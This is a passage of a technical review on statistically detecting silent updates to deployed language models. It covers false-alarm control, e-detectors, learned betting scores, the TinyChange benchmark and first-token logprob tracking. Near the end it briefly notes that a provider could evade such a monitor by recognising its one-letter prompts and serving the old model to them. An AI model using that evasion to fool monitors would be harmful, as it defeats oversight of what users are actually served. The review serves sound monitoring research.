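A more detailed formula also suggests that the printed one is too strict with many features. *Detecting multiple change points in linear models with heteroscedasticity* (2025) gives an expansion for several streams whose leading term is the same, with $T=\ln(m_1/m_0)$. It replaces the factor $T$ by

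$$T-\frac{q}{b^2}T+\frac{4}{b^2}$$

With fifty features and $b^2=80.4$, the correction lowers the factor from 0.69 to 0.31, so a nominal 5% would be about 2%. The terms the expansion leaves out may matter with so many features, but the correction is in the opposite direction from Barnett's results.

The table also probably contains a copying error. For the one-week search with 365 readings, the three rates are 34.0%, 4.8% and 4.8% with ten features, and 34.0%, 4.8% and 4.9% with fifty. The other asymptotic rates for ten features are between 16.3% and 17.5%, so the 34.0% almost certainly belongs only to the fifty-feature row.

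Some other formula or threshold must have produced the asymptotic rates of 13% to 34%. The manuscript refers readers to code on the website of the journal *Biometrics*, and running that code would show which. Until someone does, those rates are not good evidence of how the printed formula behaves. In these settings, the printed formula raises too few alarms. The column for simulated correlations passes the same check. With five features and six positions, the method's 5% threshold is about 14.7, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to 7.1%, and the reported rates are 4.1% to 4.5%.

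Better asymptotic formulas were also available for comparison. In *Detecting simultaneous variant intervals in aligned sequences*, Siegmund, Yakir and Zhang (2011) looked for short stretches of altered DNA that several people share. Their formula for sums of squares corrects for separate steps in time, which Barnett's does not, and with Gaussian noise it remains valid for stretches as short as one reading. For 100 sequences of 500 readings, it gave a 5% threshold of 85.9 (on a scale that halves the sum of squares), compared with 85.8 from 1,000 simulations. Their search varies both the start and the end of the altered stretch, so its thresholds don't carry over to a search for one recent change. *Practical and powerful kernel-based change-point detection* (2022) applies the same correction to a single change, but its derivation assumes that the number of readings on each side of the change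 grows in proportion to the whole record.

### Where the power comes from

Barnett compared the power of several tests on records of 100 readings with one to six readings after the change. Every feature shifted by half a standard deviation. Every test had more power with 20 features than with 10, and Barnett concludes that a test of a single stream would have far too little power.

Each feature adds its own $\frac{k(n-k)}{n}\delta_i^2$ to the noncentrality parameter $\lambda$. Twenty equal shifts therefore give twenty times the signal of one shift, while the standard deviation of the sum of squares under the null hypothesis grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5. With six readings after the change and the Bonferroni threshold for six positions, the chance of an alarm at the true position is about 7% for one feature, 48% for ten and 78% for twenty. One reading after the change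 is still too few, since even twenty features give only about a 6% chance.

These figures assume that all the features change at once. If only one of ten features shifts by half a standard deviation, the chance of an alarm after six readings falls to about 2%, compared with 7% when monitoring that feature alone. The nine unchanged features add noise and raise the threshold. Tracking more tokens could therefore make it harder to detect a silent update that affects only a few of them.

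Siegmund and colleagues faced the same problem, because most of the DNA changes they sought occurred in only a few people. They replaced the sum of squares with

$$\sum_{i=1}^{q}\log\left[1-p_0+p_0\,e^{U_i^2/2}\right]$$

where $p_0$ is a guess at the fraction of streams that change. A small $p_0$ pushes weak signals towards zero, so a stream has to show moderate evidence before it counts for much. Setting $p_0$ to 1 gives back half the sum of squares. In their calculations, the choice of $p_0$ mattered little within a reasonable range. With 100 sequences and only one that changed, testing each sequence separately was slightly more powerful than the combined test, but when two changed, the combined test was already much better. Barnett's conversion to normal scores could be adapted to this statistic, although its distribution at a single position is no longer chi-squared.

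### The patient whose behaviour changed

Barnett also applied the test to a patient with schizophrenia in a pilot study in Boston. An app on the patient's phone recorded movements and calls, and Barnett used these to calculate seven daily features, including hours at home, distance travelled, the number of contacts called and how closely each day followed the usual routine. The patient relapsed and entered hospital after six weeks. Barnett ran the likelihood ratio test on the 39 days of data before the relapse, searching for a change in the last week. The test detected one two days before the relapse, with a p-value of 0.041. The patient had begun to call more people, return more calls, spend less time at home and travel further, although none of the seven features stood out much on its own.

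Two other tests, Hotelling's $T^2$ and a multivariate cumulative sum chart, found nothing. Hotelling's $T^2$ checks for single unusual days. The chart adds up deviations from the baseline, and Barnett tried it with two settings.

This example shows that the method can run on real data, but it's weak evidence that the method predicts relapses. Barnett chose the week to test because a relapse had followed it, and a p-value of 0.041 or lower would occur by chance in about one test in 24. The result also depends on the choice of correction, since Bonferroni would give roughly 0.06. The model also assumes that features are independent, which is doubtful here because a patient who travels further usually spends less time at home. Barnett acknowledges that marginal significance would not be enough in practice, where the test would run repeatedly.

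A larger study of a similar idea had mixed results. Cohen, Naslund and colleagues (2023), in *Relapse prediction in schizophrenia with smartphone digital phenotyping during COVID-19*, followed 76 patients, 20 of whom relapsed, and calculated a p-value for each day. The review *Psychotic relapse prediction via biomarker monitoring* reports that anomalies were about twice as frequent in the month before a relapse as at other times, but only 13 of the 188 days with a p-value below 0.005 were connected with a relapse. The p-values may still have been accurate and the changes real, since people's behaviour changes for many reasons other than relapse.

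### How much the method gains over Bonferroni

Bonferroni needs no correlations, simulation or numerical integration. For five features and six positions, the thresholds for the largest $Z_k$ are:

| Method | Threshold at 5% | Threshold at 1 in 14,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One position, fixed in advance (no search) | 11.1 | 26.5 |
| Six positions, Barnett's method | 14.7 | 30.3 |
| Six positions, Bonferroni | 15.5 | 30.5 |

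Searching six positions makes most of the increase from 11.1 to 15.5 unavoidable. The false-alarm rates in Barnett's simulations suggest that a perfectly calibrated 5% threshold would be a little over 14, so Bonferroni's threshold is too high by somewhat more than 1 and the new method's by about 0.5.

The new method has slightly more power than Bonferroni. In the example with ten features, a change of half a standard deviation and six new readings, it raises the chance of an alarm at the true position from 48% to 52%. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 14,000, which suits hourly monitoring, the gain is less than one percentage point. The gain is smaller because two positions rarely both exceed a very high threshold by chance, so the sum of their separate probabilities, which Bonferroni uses, is almost exactly the probability that at least one does.

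Bonferroni's guarantee also holds at every false-alarm rate, but the new method's accuracy depends on a normal approximation. Barnett tested that approximation only at the 5% level, with too few series to check a rate of 1 in 14,000. Both methods need the correct chi-squared distribution at each position, so neither protects against a wrong variance or noise that is correlated over time.

The new method helps more when the search covers many closely spaced positions. In the single-stream search of 99 positions, accounting for the correlations lowered the 5% threshold by about a fifth. An hourly monitor that searches the last day or two would benefit less than that search but more than the six-position search.

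### What direct simulation costs

Simulating $Q$ directly avoids any normal approximation. The p-value is then the share of simulated values at least as large as the observed one. Barnett argues that this takes too much computation at the small significance levels that repeated monitoring requires.

With $B$ simulated series, the standard error of the estimated p-value, as a fraction of the true value $p$, is

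$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pB}}$$

A relative error of 5% therefore requires 7,600 series when $p$ is 0.05, but about 4 million when $p$ is 0.0001, because at the smaller $p$ only one series in 10,000 produces a value large enough to count.

Barnett's method uses simulation only to estimate the correlations, and every simulated series improves those estimates. The variance of the p-value is approximately $c_a p^2/B$, so the relative error is about $\sqrt{c_a/B}$. The factor $c_a$ depends on the threshold, but Barnett proves that it grows no faster than $(\log p)^2$. Between $p=0.05$ and $p=0.0001$, that limit rises about ninefold, while the number of series needed for direct simulation rises more than 500-fold.

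This comparison counts only random error, because it treats the p-value from the multivariate normal distribution as the true one. It leaves out the error from using that distribution. In the one-week simulations with five features, a nominal rate of 5% was actually 4.1% to 4.5%, an error of 10% to 18% of the nominal rate. Simulating more series will not remove this error. Direct simulation does not have this bias if the noise model is right.

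Simulating four million series also takes little computation today. Each series needs only the last six readings and the average of the earlier ones for every feature. With five features, that makes 35 random numbers per series and 140 million in total, which an ordinary laptop can generate in seconds. A monitor needs to run the simulation only once, because the distribution of $Q$ without a change depends only on the number of features, the length of the record and the search range. It can then store the threshold and use it for every endpoint and every hour.

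Balakrishnan, Bordes and colleagues (2016), in *Single change-point detection methods for small lifetime samples*, applied this approach to failure times. They chose test statistics whose distribution, when nothing has changed, does not depend on the unknown failure rate, so critical values for small samples can be computed by simulation.

A test can also be valid with far fewer simulated series than an accurate estimate requires. If $r$ of the $B$ simulated values are at least as large as the observed one, then $(r+1)/(B+1)$ is a valid p-value for any $B$. An alarm at 1 in 14,000 is therefore possible with as few as 13,999 series, although a small $B$ reduces power somewhat.

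More efficient sampling removes most of the remaining computation. *Importance sampling the union of rare events* (2017) shows how to estimate the probability that at least one of several rare events occurs, and applies the method to power grid failures. In the change-point problem, each event is that the statistic at one position exceeds the threshold. The method picks a position at random, with probability proportional to its chance of exceeding the threshold, and generates data in which the statistic at that position exceeds it. It then counts the positions where the statistic exceeds the threshold in those data. The estimate is the Bonferroni sum multiplied by the average reciprocal of this count.

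Every sample now contains the rare event. With six positions, one divided by the count is always between 1/6 and 1, so about 400 samples are enough for a relative error of 5%, however small the p-value. If no sample has two positions above the threshold, the estimate equals the Bonferroni bound, which is then close to the true p-value. In the paper's examples, this method was more accurate than `mvtnorm`, a standard package for integrating multivariate normal distributions, when the events were rare, but less accurate when they were not.

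Barnett's argument about computation is stronger when each stream needs its own simulation. Martin and colleagues, a team that includes Barnett, simulate separately for each patient in their 2026 work on phone data. They adjust each patient's features for the day of the week and shuffle the residuals to generate series without a change, rather than using the 2023 p-value. Stored thresholds would not work here, because each patient's data give a different null distribution. But the 2023 shortcut would not be a straightforward replacement for shuffling, since it requires the statistic's distribution at each position to convert the statistic to a normal score. At the 5% level that Martin and colleagues use, a few thousand shuffles per test are enough for a reasonably accurate threshold.

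## Estimated baselines and repeated checks

Barnett's p-value is accurate for one window if the noise has a known variance and the features are independent. A working monitor has to estimate the variances and correlations from a limited baseline, and it runs a new check every hour. Estimation errors and repeated checks both cause extra false alarms, and they make each other worse because repeated checks need very low false-alarm rates, which estimation errors distort the most.

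### Ten features and thirty baseline readings

The simplest check involves no search over positions. A monitor has 30 baseline readings of ten features and asks whether one new reading $Y$ is consistent with them. If it had the true mean $\mu$ and the true covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the table of variances and covariances), the squared distance $(Y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(Y-\mu)$ would follow a chi-squared distribution with ten degrees of freedom and exceed 18.3 with probability 5%. With the sample mean $\bar Y$ and the sample covariance matrix $S$ in their place, the distance becomes Hotelling's statistic:

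$$T^2=(Y-\bar Y)^\top S^{-1}(Y-\bar Y)$$

Error in the estimated mean alone would raise the false-alarm rate only from 5% to 6%. Most of the extra false alarms come from error in the estimated covariance matrix, $S$. It has 55 separate entries, and with only 30 readings, some combination of the features will by chance have varied far less than it normally does. Inverting $S$ magnifies deviations in such combinations. On average, $S^{-1}$ is too large by a factor of 29/18, or about 1.6.

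For $n$ independent Gaussian baseline readings of $q$ features, the exact distribution is

$$T^2\sim\left(1+\frac1n\right)\frac{q(n-1)}{n-q}\,F_{q,\,n-q}$$

where $F$ is the F distribution, which describes the ratio of two independent variance estimates. With $q=10$ and $n=30$, the multiplier is 15.0. An F variable with 10 and 20 degrees of freedom exceeds 2.35 with probability 5%, so the correct cutoff is about 35. The chi-squared cutoff of 18.3 corresponds to an F value of only 1.22, which an unchanged model exceeds about a third of the time.

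| Intended false-alarm rate | Chi-squared cutoff | Actual rate at that cutoff | Correct cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.3 | 34% | 35 |
| 1% | 23.2 | 19% | 50 |
| 1 in 14,000 | 36.4 | 4.4% | 113 |

In the bottom row, which is the relevant one for hourly monitoring, the chi-squared cutoff gives about 600 times as many false alarms as it should. A longer baseline reduces the excess only gradually. With 100 baseline readings, the nominal 5% check still has a false-alarm rate of 11%.

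The correct cutoff also depends on whether the baseline includes the reading under test. Martin and colleagues' version of Hotelling's test computes the mean and covariance from all the days in the record, so an unusual day inflates the covariance matrix it is measured against. With a 31-day record, $T^2$ can never exceed 29, so a cutoff of 35 would never raise an alarm. The correct 5% cutoff for a single day is 15.7. Martin and colleagues avoid this problem by recalculating the statistic on each shuffled series, so the threshold accounts for estimation error.

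If the features are independent, as Barnett's model assumes, and the monitor estimates only the ten variances from 30 readings, the nominal 5% check has a false-alarm rate of roughly 10%, much lower than 34%. But logprobs of competing tokens are unlikely to be independent, because the tokens' probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Suppose every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5 and the monitor knows the variances exactly. If it adds up the ten squared deviations as though the features were independent, the nominal 5% check has a false-alarm rate of 12%, and a check with a nominal rate of 1 in 14,000 has a true rate of about 1 in 60.

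### One baseline serves every check

The F distribution gives the right false-alarm rate on average over many possible baselines. But a monitor has only one baseline and may use it for months. If the variance in its first 30 readings happened to be too low, the same error affects every later check.

With a single feature, a known mean and a variance estimated from 30 readings, the estimate falls between 0.55 and 1.58 times the true variance in 95% of baselines. A check designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 14.5% at the lower end of that range and 1.4% at the upper end. For a check designed for 1 in 14,000, the rates are about 1 in 320 and 1 in 1.6 million. If two people follow the same procedure on the same unchanged endpoint, one could therefore see a false alarm every two weeks and the other practically never. A cutoff that allows for the estimated variance corrects the average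 false-alarm rate, but only more baseline readings narrow the spread.

Repeated checks accumulate false alarms even when the baseline is known exactly. Checking hourly at the 5% level, or 8,760 times a year, produces an expected 438 false alarms. Reducing the expected number to one a year requires a level of 1/8,760, or about 0.00011.

These expected counts hold however much the windows overlap, because the expected number of alarms is the sum of the probabilities for the individual checks. But overlap makes false alarms cluster. Suppose each check compares the average of the last 24 readings with a known baseline. Neighbouring averages then share 23 readings and have a correlation of 0.96. The 438 alarms arrive in about 117 runs, averaging nearly four alarms each. The probability of at least one false alarm during a day of 24 checks is at most 36%, compared with 71% for independent checks.

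The runs get shorter as the threshold rises. At a level of 0.00011, a run contains about two alarms, and the probability of any false alarm in a year is at most 45%, compared with 63% for independent checks. Overlap therefore lowers the false-alarm probability, but a strict level is still needed. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of checks, limits the probability of any false alarm over the whole period to 5%.

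Martin and colleagues did not make this correction when they applied their new test and three older ones to phone data from 41 young people with unstable moods. They tested each day at the 5% level and restarted after every detection. Their new test found 99 changes in 31 people, while the older tests each found 31 to 33 changes. The most similar pair of tests shared 15% of their change-points, and the new test shared only 2% with the cumulative sum chart. Nobody knows which changes were real, and different tests are sensitive to different changes, but so little overlap is what we would expect if many detections were noise. Martin and colleagues think repeated testing at the 5% level probably contributed to the number of detections. Other monitors have the same problem. In one test, a rolling z-test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams.

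### Which false-alarm guarantee

A monitor can limit the false-alarm probability over a period, or it can guarantee a minimum average run length. Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2019), in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection*, argue for limiting the probability. If the probability of a false alarm within $N$ checks is at most $\alpha$, the monitor completes all $N$ checks without one with probability at least $1-\alpha$, so the average run length is at least $N(1-\alpha)$.

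A long average run length doesn't guarantee that early false alarms are rare. A monitor that raises a false alarm at the first check half the time, and otherwise after 2,000 hours, has an average run length of about 1,000 hours, but few people would accept it. Kuhn and colleagues point out that alarm times can vary widely even when the average run length is long. Averaging over baselines is prone to this problem, because a few baselines that almost never cause false alarms can raise the average enough to hide many that cause them often.

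Limiting the false-alarm probability in one period also doesn't by itself limit it in later periods. Kuhn and colleagues discuss a stricter criterion, which limits the probability in every stretch of $N$ checks, given that no alarm came before it. Exact thresholds for this criterion are hard to calculate. But when readings are independent or weakly dependent and false alarms are rare, the time to a false alarm is approximately exponential. The probability of a false alarm in a later month, given no earlier alarm, is then about the same as in the first month, so limiting it in the first month is usually enough.

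The strictest guarantee limits the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm. This matters for estimating when the change happened. Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, prove that if a monitor has a finite average run length, no set of past dates can contain the true change-point with a guaranteed unconditional probability, because the alarm may be false and the change may come later or never. If the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$, a set of dates can contain the true change-point with probability at least $1-\alpha-\delta$, where $\alpha$ is the error allowed in choosing the dates. With a finite average run length, the probability can be guaranteed only on the condition that the alarm came after the change.

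### From CUSUM to betting

The usual alternative to testing a new window every hour is a running total. The classic version is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which Page introduced in 1954. It needs the density of the readings before the change, $f_0$, and after it, $f_1$, and updates one number with each reading $X_t$:

$$C_t=\max(C_{t-1},0)+\log\frac{f_1(X_t)}{f_0(X_t)}$$

Evidence for a change raises the running total, and evidence against it lowers the total. If the total falls below zero, the next step starts from zero. If the change raises the mean by one standard deviation, and $X_t$ measures standard deviations above the baseline mean, each step adds $X_t-0.5$. The readings 0.2, −0.6, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.8 then give totals of −0.3, −1.1, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.6. An alarm threshold of $\log A$ guarantees an average of at least $A$ readings before a false alarm, so a threshold of 6.9 guarantees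 an average of about 1,000 or more.

CUSUM searches the whole past without storing it, and when both densities are known, no method with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay. After a silent update, however, $f_1$ is unknown. Replacing it with the best-fitting alternative leads back to the likelihood ratio test, which has to search over possible change positions. *E-detectors* points out that this search takes more computation with every reading unless the monitor uses a window, and that the best window length depends on the unknown size of the change.

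An e-process keeps the running total but doesn't require a known $f_1$. It is easiest to understand as a bettor's wealth. The bettor starts with 1 unit and bets that the model has changed, at odds that make the expected profit zero or negative if it has not. After each reading, the wealth is multiplied by $1+\lambda r_t$, where $r_t$ is the return and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. Ville's inequality states that if nothing has changed,

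$$\Pr\left(\sup_t E_t\ge\frac1\alpha\right)\le\alpha$$

where $E_t$ is the wealth after reading $t$. With a fair game, the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most 5%. The bound covers all future times at once, so the user can look after every reading, pause, or continue after a suspicious result. Xie recommends this kind of guarantee for language models because people query them repeatedly and decide what to do next from what they have seen.

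Suppose an unchanged model answers "yes" to a prompt half the time. The return is +0.5 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no", and $\lambda=1$, so each "yes" multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each "no" by 0.5. Eight "yes" answers in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 25.6, which is above the threshold of 20 for an alarm at the 5% level. If an update raises the rate of "yes" to 90%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.296 per answer, and the wealth reaches 20 after about ten answers.

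That delay assumes betting starts at the moment of the change. On unchanged data, the logarithm of the bettor's wealth falls by 0.144 per answer on average. After a day of hourly answers, the bettor typically has 0.03 units left, and detecting the same update then takes about 22 answers instead of ten.

An e-detector solves this by starting a new bet of 1 unit at every reading and adding up the wealth. If all the active bets use the same returns, the total follows a simple rule:

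$$M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda r_t)$$

After $t$ readings the bettor has put in $t$ units, so without a change the expected value of the total $M_t$ can't exceed $t$. This also holds at any stopping time $\tau$, so $\mathbb E[M_\tau]\le\mathbb E[\tau]$. If the alarm comes when $M_t$ reaches $A$, the average run length must therefore be at least $A$. The argument requires only that the game be fair, so it works with small samples and any shape of distribution. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors were the first methods with a proven lower bound on the average run length for many problems in which the distribution has no fixed form.

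### What the guarantees cost in delay

The game is fair only if the bettor knows what to expect from an unchanged model. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* removes this requirement for some problems by running a separate e-detector for every possible baseline and using the one with the least wealth. An alarm then means that no single baseline fits the whole record. The guarantee on the average run length holds for any sample size. The probability of a false alarm within $m$ readings is at most $m/A$, so keeping this bound at 5% for 720 hourly readings requires $A=14{,}400$.

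To limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, the method gives later bets less and less starting money, so that the total stake never exceeds 1 unit. A change after $T$ readings then has to overcome a penalty that grows roughly like $\log T$. For Gaussian noise with a known variance, a shift of one standard deviation and 500 earlier readings, the leading terms of the theory give these delays:

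| Guarantee | Approximate delay in readings |
|---|---|
| Average run length of at least 1,000 readings | 14 |
| False-alarm probability of at most 5% in 720 readings | 19 |
| False-alarm probability of at most 5% over unlimited time | 27 |

The delay formulas are asymptotic, unlike the false-alarm guarantees. They assume high thresholds and a long record before the change, and they somewhat underestimate the delay. In 4,000 simulations with $A=1{,}000$, the average delay was 17.3 readings instead of the predicted 14. For a shift of two standard deviations, it was 5.2. An older method that repeatedly computes confidence intervals took 28.5 and 6.3 readings, respectively.

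A window test with a strict enough threshold is about as fast as the e-detector. If it searches the last 24 positions at each of 720 checks, the Bonferroni threshold for a total false-alarm probability of 5% is about 21.9. After 500 earlier readings, a shift of one standard deviation has roughly a one-half chance of bringing the likelihood ratio statistic at the true position to that level within about 23 readings. The e-detector with $A=14{,}400$ needs about 24 readings if it exceeds its theoretical delay by the same proportion as in the simulations. E-detectors therefore don't avoid the extra delay that comes with repeated checks. Their advantage is that they need no fixed window or end date, and this one also works for non-Gaussian noise with sufficiently light tails.

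An unknown variance adds more delay. One version of the method for Gaussian readings allows any variance, and its theoretical delay for a shift of one standard deviation is 20 readings, compared with 14 when the variance is known. For a shift of two standard deviations, the delay is two and a half times as long as with a known variance. Another version estimates the variance from the record, which removes the extra delay only if the change comes late enough.

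If the change comes early, waiting longer may not help. Suppose a model changes by one standard deviation after only five readings, and the monitor has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm. The paper proves that no such monitor can detect the change with a probability above 46%, even with unlimited data afterwards. The readings after the change look like those of an unchanged model with a different baseline, and the five earlier readings are too few to rule that out.

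Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, study monitoring over a limited period. They show that a CUSUM with a constant threshold is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, so a monitor with no planned end date needs a threshold that rises over time. They also derive a lower limit on the delay for any method. For a shift of one standard deviation, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of exceeding the delay, the leading terms of this limit give about 9.5 readings for a month of hourly checks and 12 for a year. Extending the guarantee from a month to a year therefore raises the limit by only about 2.5 readings.

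Their practical method for unknown means is much slower. It uses the likelihood ratio test with a threshold that is valid at every sample size, but after 720 readings that threshold is about 118 on the scale of the likelihood ratio statistic. A plain Bonferroni sum over every position and every check in the month gives 32 for the same class of noise. Unlike the Bonferroni threshold, theirs doesn't need a planned end date. However, their limit on the delay requires at least 470 baseline readings for a shift of one standard deviation, or almost three weeks of hourly queries, so the guarantee is of little use with small samples.

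### Learning what to bet on

All these methods need someone to choose a score in advance, and a score that suits one kind of change can miss another. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) let the bettor learn the score as the data arrive. Their October 2026 study applies e-detectors to text and images.

Before each new item, the method estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to distinguish the items before that date from those after it. The classifier, $\hat f_t$, gives high scores to items that look new. The return is the score of the next item $X_t$ minus the average score of $m$ calibration items $Z_1,\dots,Z_m$, which come from before any change:

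$$r_{m,t}=\hat f_t(X_t)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\hat f_t(Z_i)$$

The bettor may choose the classifier by any method that uses only past items and not the calibration set. If it used the calibration set, it could pick a score that happened to be low there, and the game would no longer be fair.

Even then the game is only approximately fair, because the average of $m$ items isn't the true mean. Zhou and colleagues therefore call the method an asymptotic e-detector. They prove that the average run length reaches its target in the limit as $m$ grows, if the items are independent and the classifiers are bounded and not too complex. The theorem doesn't give the rate of convergence or cover the false-alarm probability over a period.

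A fixed calibration set causes the same persistent error as a fixed baseline. In one of their simulations, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, so the average of 30 scores is typically off by about 0.04. If that average is 0.04 too low, a bettor with $\lambda=0.5$ gains an average of 2% per reading even when the model hasn't changed. The expected total wealth then reaches 300 after about 96 readings, rather than after 300 readings.

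Simulation suggests that this matters less than one might fear. Zhou and colleagues ran 2,000 unchanged streams per setting, with 10, 30, 100 or 1,000 calibration items and targets of up to 10,000 readings. The average run length met its target except with 10 items and a target of 10,000. At a target of 300, they also compared the alarm times with those of a detector that knew the true mean. The distributions were similar with 30 calibration items, but some alarms came earlier with fewer. This comparison is more reassuring than the average run length, because a few very long runs can raise an average and hide early alarms. But it averages over calibration sets, so it doesn't show how one unlucky set behaves.

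They then used 30 calibration items on three collections of real data:

- In restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned ambiance rose from 52% to 88%.
- In bird photographs, the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or in a second version the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%.
- In a rheumatology department, an AI scribe drafted clinical notes and doctors corrected them. The vendor updated the model on 25 February 2026 and disclosed nothing specific beyond the date. Each item was the set of corrections to one draft.

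The learned scores came from three sources. The first was embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text or image. The second was a sparse autoencoder, a network that recodes an embedding as a few active features. The third was a set of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4.1 mini proposed about the items, such as whether a review mentions the atmosphere. An ensemble averaged the embedding and question-based detectors, which keeps the guarantee because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. The comparison monitors used fixed scores.

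On the reviews, the question-based detector had the shortest delay, only slightly longer than that of a monitor given the true direction of the change, and the ensemble came second. On the birds, their order was reversed. On the scribe notes, the ensemble and the embeddings were fastest, and every learned score was much faster than the fixed ones. The update had changed the drafts in many ways at once, which suits embeddings, whereas questions work best when only one or two attributes change. Writing down the expected change in advance worked surprisingly badly. A fixed score built from a description of reviews about ambiance was slow even though it described the right change.

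These delays count a missed change as detected at the end of the stream, after 300 new items for the reviews and birds and 150 for the notes, so they understate the delay of any monitor that misses changes. The detectors also placed no bets on the first 30 items, or the first 75 for the notes. At one reading an hour, that is one to three days without protection, on top of the time spent collecting the calibration set.

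The scribe experiment is the closest to a silent update, since it uses a real change to a deployed product. But the corrections depend on the doctors as well as the model, so a change in how carefully doctors edit would look like a change in the model. Zhou and colleagues built each stream by drawing notes at random from the 60 days before and the 60 days after the update, which removes any gradual drift within each period. A live monitor would have to handle that drift. They checked false alarms on unchanged streams of reviews and birds but not of notes, and only for the detectors that don't use a language model. They argue that the question-based detector has the same false alarm guarantee by construction.

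That argument holds only if the language model answering the questions stays the same. If its provider silently updates it, its answers can change while the monitored system does not, and the monitor may raise a false alarm. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this risk and leave it to future work. A cautious user could run the questions on a model with downloaded weights, or regularly rerun them on the calibration items and check that the answers haven't changed.

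## Experiments on altered models: monitoring the first token

When a live service changes, outsiders seldom learn exactly what changed or when, so they can't count the changes that a monitor misses. Chauvin and colleagues avoided this problem by making their own changes to open-weight models and testing whether a monitor could tell the altered copies from the originals. They built two monitors, one for APIs that return logprobs and one for APIs that return only text. Both use only the first token of each answer, and neither assumes Gaussian noise.

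### The TinyChange benchmark

TinyChange, the benchmark from the 2025 study, turns one model into 58 altered copies. The copies form five series, and the size of the alteration doubles at each step:

- Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, using between 1 and 512 training examples (10 copies).
- LoRA fine-tuning uses the same numbers of examples but freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices (10 copies).
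- Pruning by magnitude removes the smallest weights, from 1 in 1,024 up to all of them (11 copies).
- Random pruning removes the same fractions, chosen at random (11 copies).
- Noise adds a random Gaussian amount to every weight, with a standard deviation between 0.00003 and 1 (16 copies).

The training examples are real exchanges between users and GPT-4. Chauvin and colleagues chose them because they resemble what the models already produce, which makes the changes subtle, as most changes to commercial models probably are. They made 290 altered copies of five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They then collected 10,000 first-token readings per prompt from each original and copy, mixing their prompts with unrelated user requests to imitate a busy server.

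An average over these copies depends on how many of them are easy to detect. Any method should detect a model with no weights left, for example. TinyChange also alters only weights and includes no quantized models, new system prompts or misrouted requests, although changes of these kinds caused several of the real incidents at Anthropic. Such changes would probably shift the first token's logprobs too, but the benchmark doesn't measure by how much.

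### Logprob tracking

Logprob tracking sends the letter "x" and compares the average logprob of each token before and after. An API returns only the top 5 to 20 tokens, so a token can appear in one reading and be absent from the next. The method assigns a missing token the lowest logprob returned in that reading, since its actual logprob can't be higher. The statistic $S$ covers every token that appeared at least once.

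Each test in the benchmark compared ten readings from the original with ten from an altered copy. The two rival methods were a set of 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of longer answers. The costs assume one round of queries an hour at GPT-4.1 prices:

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
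| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so logprob tracking's clear advantage over the algebra questions is its lower cost. The methods differ more on small changes than the averages show. By the standard of a 0.9 AUC, logprob tracking reliably detected the removal of 1 weight in 1,024, the smallest amount of pruning in the benchmark. The algebra questions needed the removal of 1 weight in 16, and Model Equality Testing needed the removal of half of the weights. The choice of prompt hardly mattered, as the longest prompt, with 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about 0.01 over a single letter.

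Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA fine-tuning. After 256 training steps, a LoRA copy of the smallest model was about as far from the original as an ordinary fine-tuned copy after one step. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to LoRA's small add-on matrices, which can reproduce only part of a full update. That may not be the whole reason, since the LoRA update was 3,000 times smaller than the ordinary one after one step. TinyChange uses the same very low learning rate for both, but developers usually train LoRA at a higher one. Real LoRA updates may therefore be easier to detect than these.

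Monitoring the first token cannot detect some changes. A provider could shorten its answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which would leave the first token unchanged. It could also recognise the monitor's one-letter prompts and keep serving the old model for them, although Chauvin and colleagues think the risk of exposure would discourage this.

### What 1,000 clean tests can show

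The benchmark calculates the AUC from $S$ itself, so the result doesn't show whether the p-values are accurate. Suppose that some threshold gave no false alarms in the 1,000 comparisons of an original with itself. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminds surgeons, who face the same question when an operation has had no complications so far, that if an event has not occurred in $n$ cases, the 95% upper limit for its probability is $3/n$. For the false alarms, that limit would be 0.3%.

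For 1,000 tests, the limit is a false-alarm rate of 0.003. An hourly monitor with that rate would raise about 26 false alarms a year. Confirming a rate of 0.0001 would take 30,000 tests without a false alarm.

More tests would be easy to run, because there are a huge number of ways to draw 20 readings from a pool of 10,000. But they would measure only the noise in one laboratory run. Drawing the readings at random also scrambles their order, so the experiment can't reveal false alarms caused by slow drift in the readings over hours or days.

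A permutation test instead gets its false-alarm rate by counting the ways to split the readings into two groups. Ten readings per group give 92,378 distinct results, so the p-value can be as low as 0.000011, low enough for an alarm at the 0.0001 level.

The formula in the 2025 study doesn't quite achieve this. Its p-value is the fraction of $B$ random shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. If there are none, the p-value is zero, which is significant at every threshold. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, calculate that the probability of this is about $1/(B+1)$ when nothing has changed. With 1,000 shuffles, an hourly monitor would get about nine p-values of exactly zero in a year from an endpoint that never changed.

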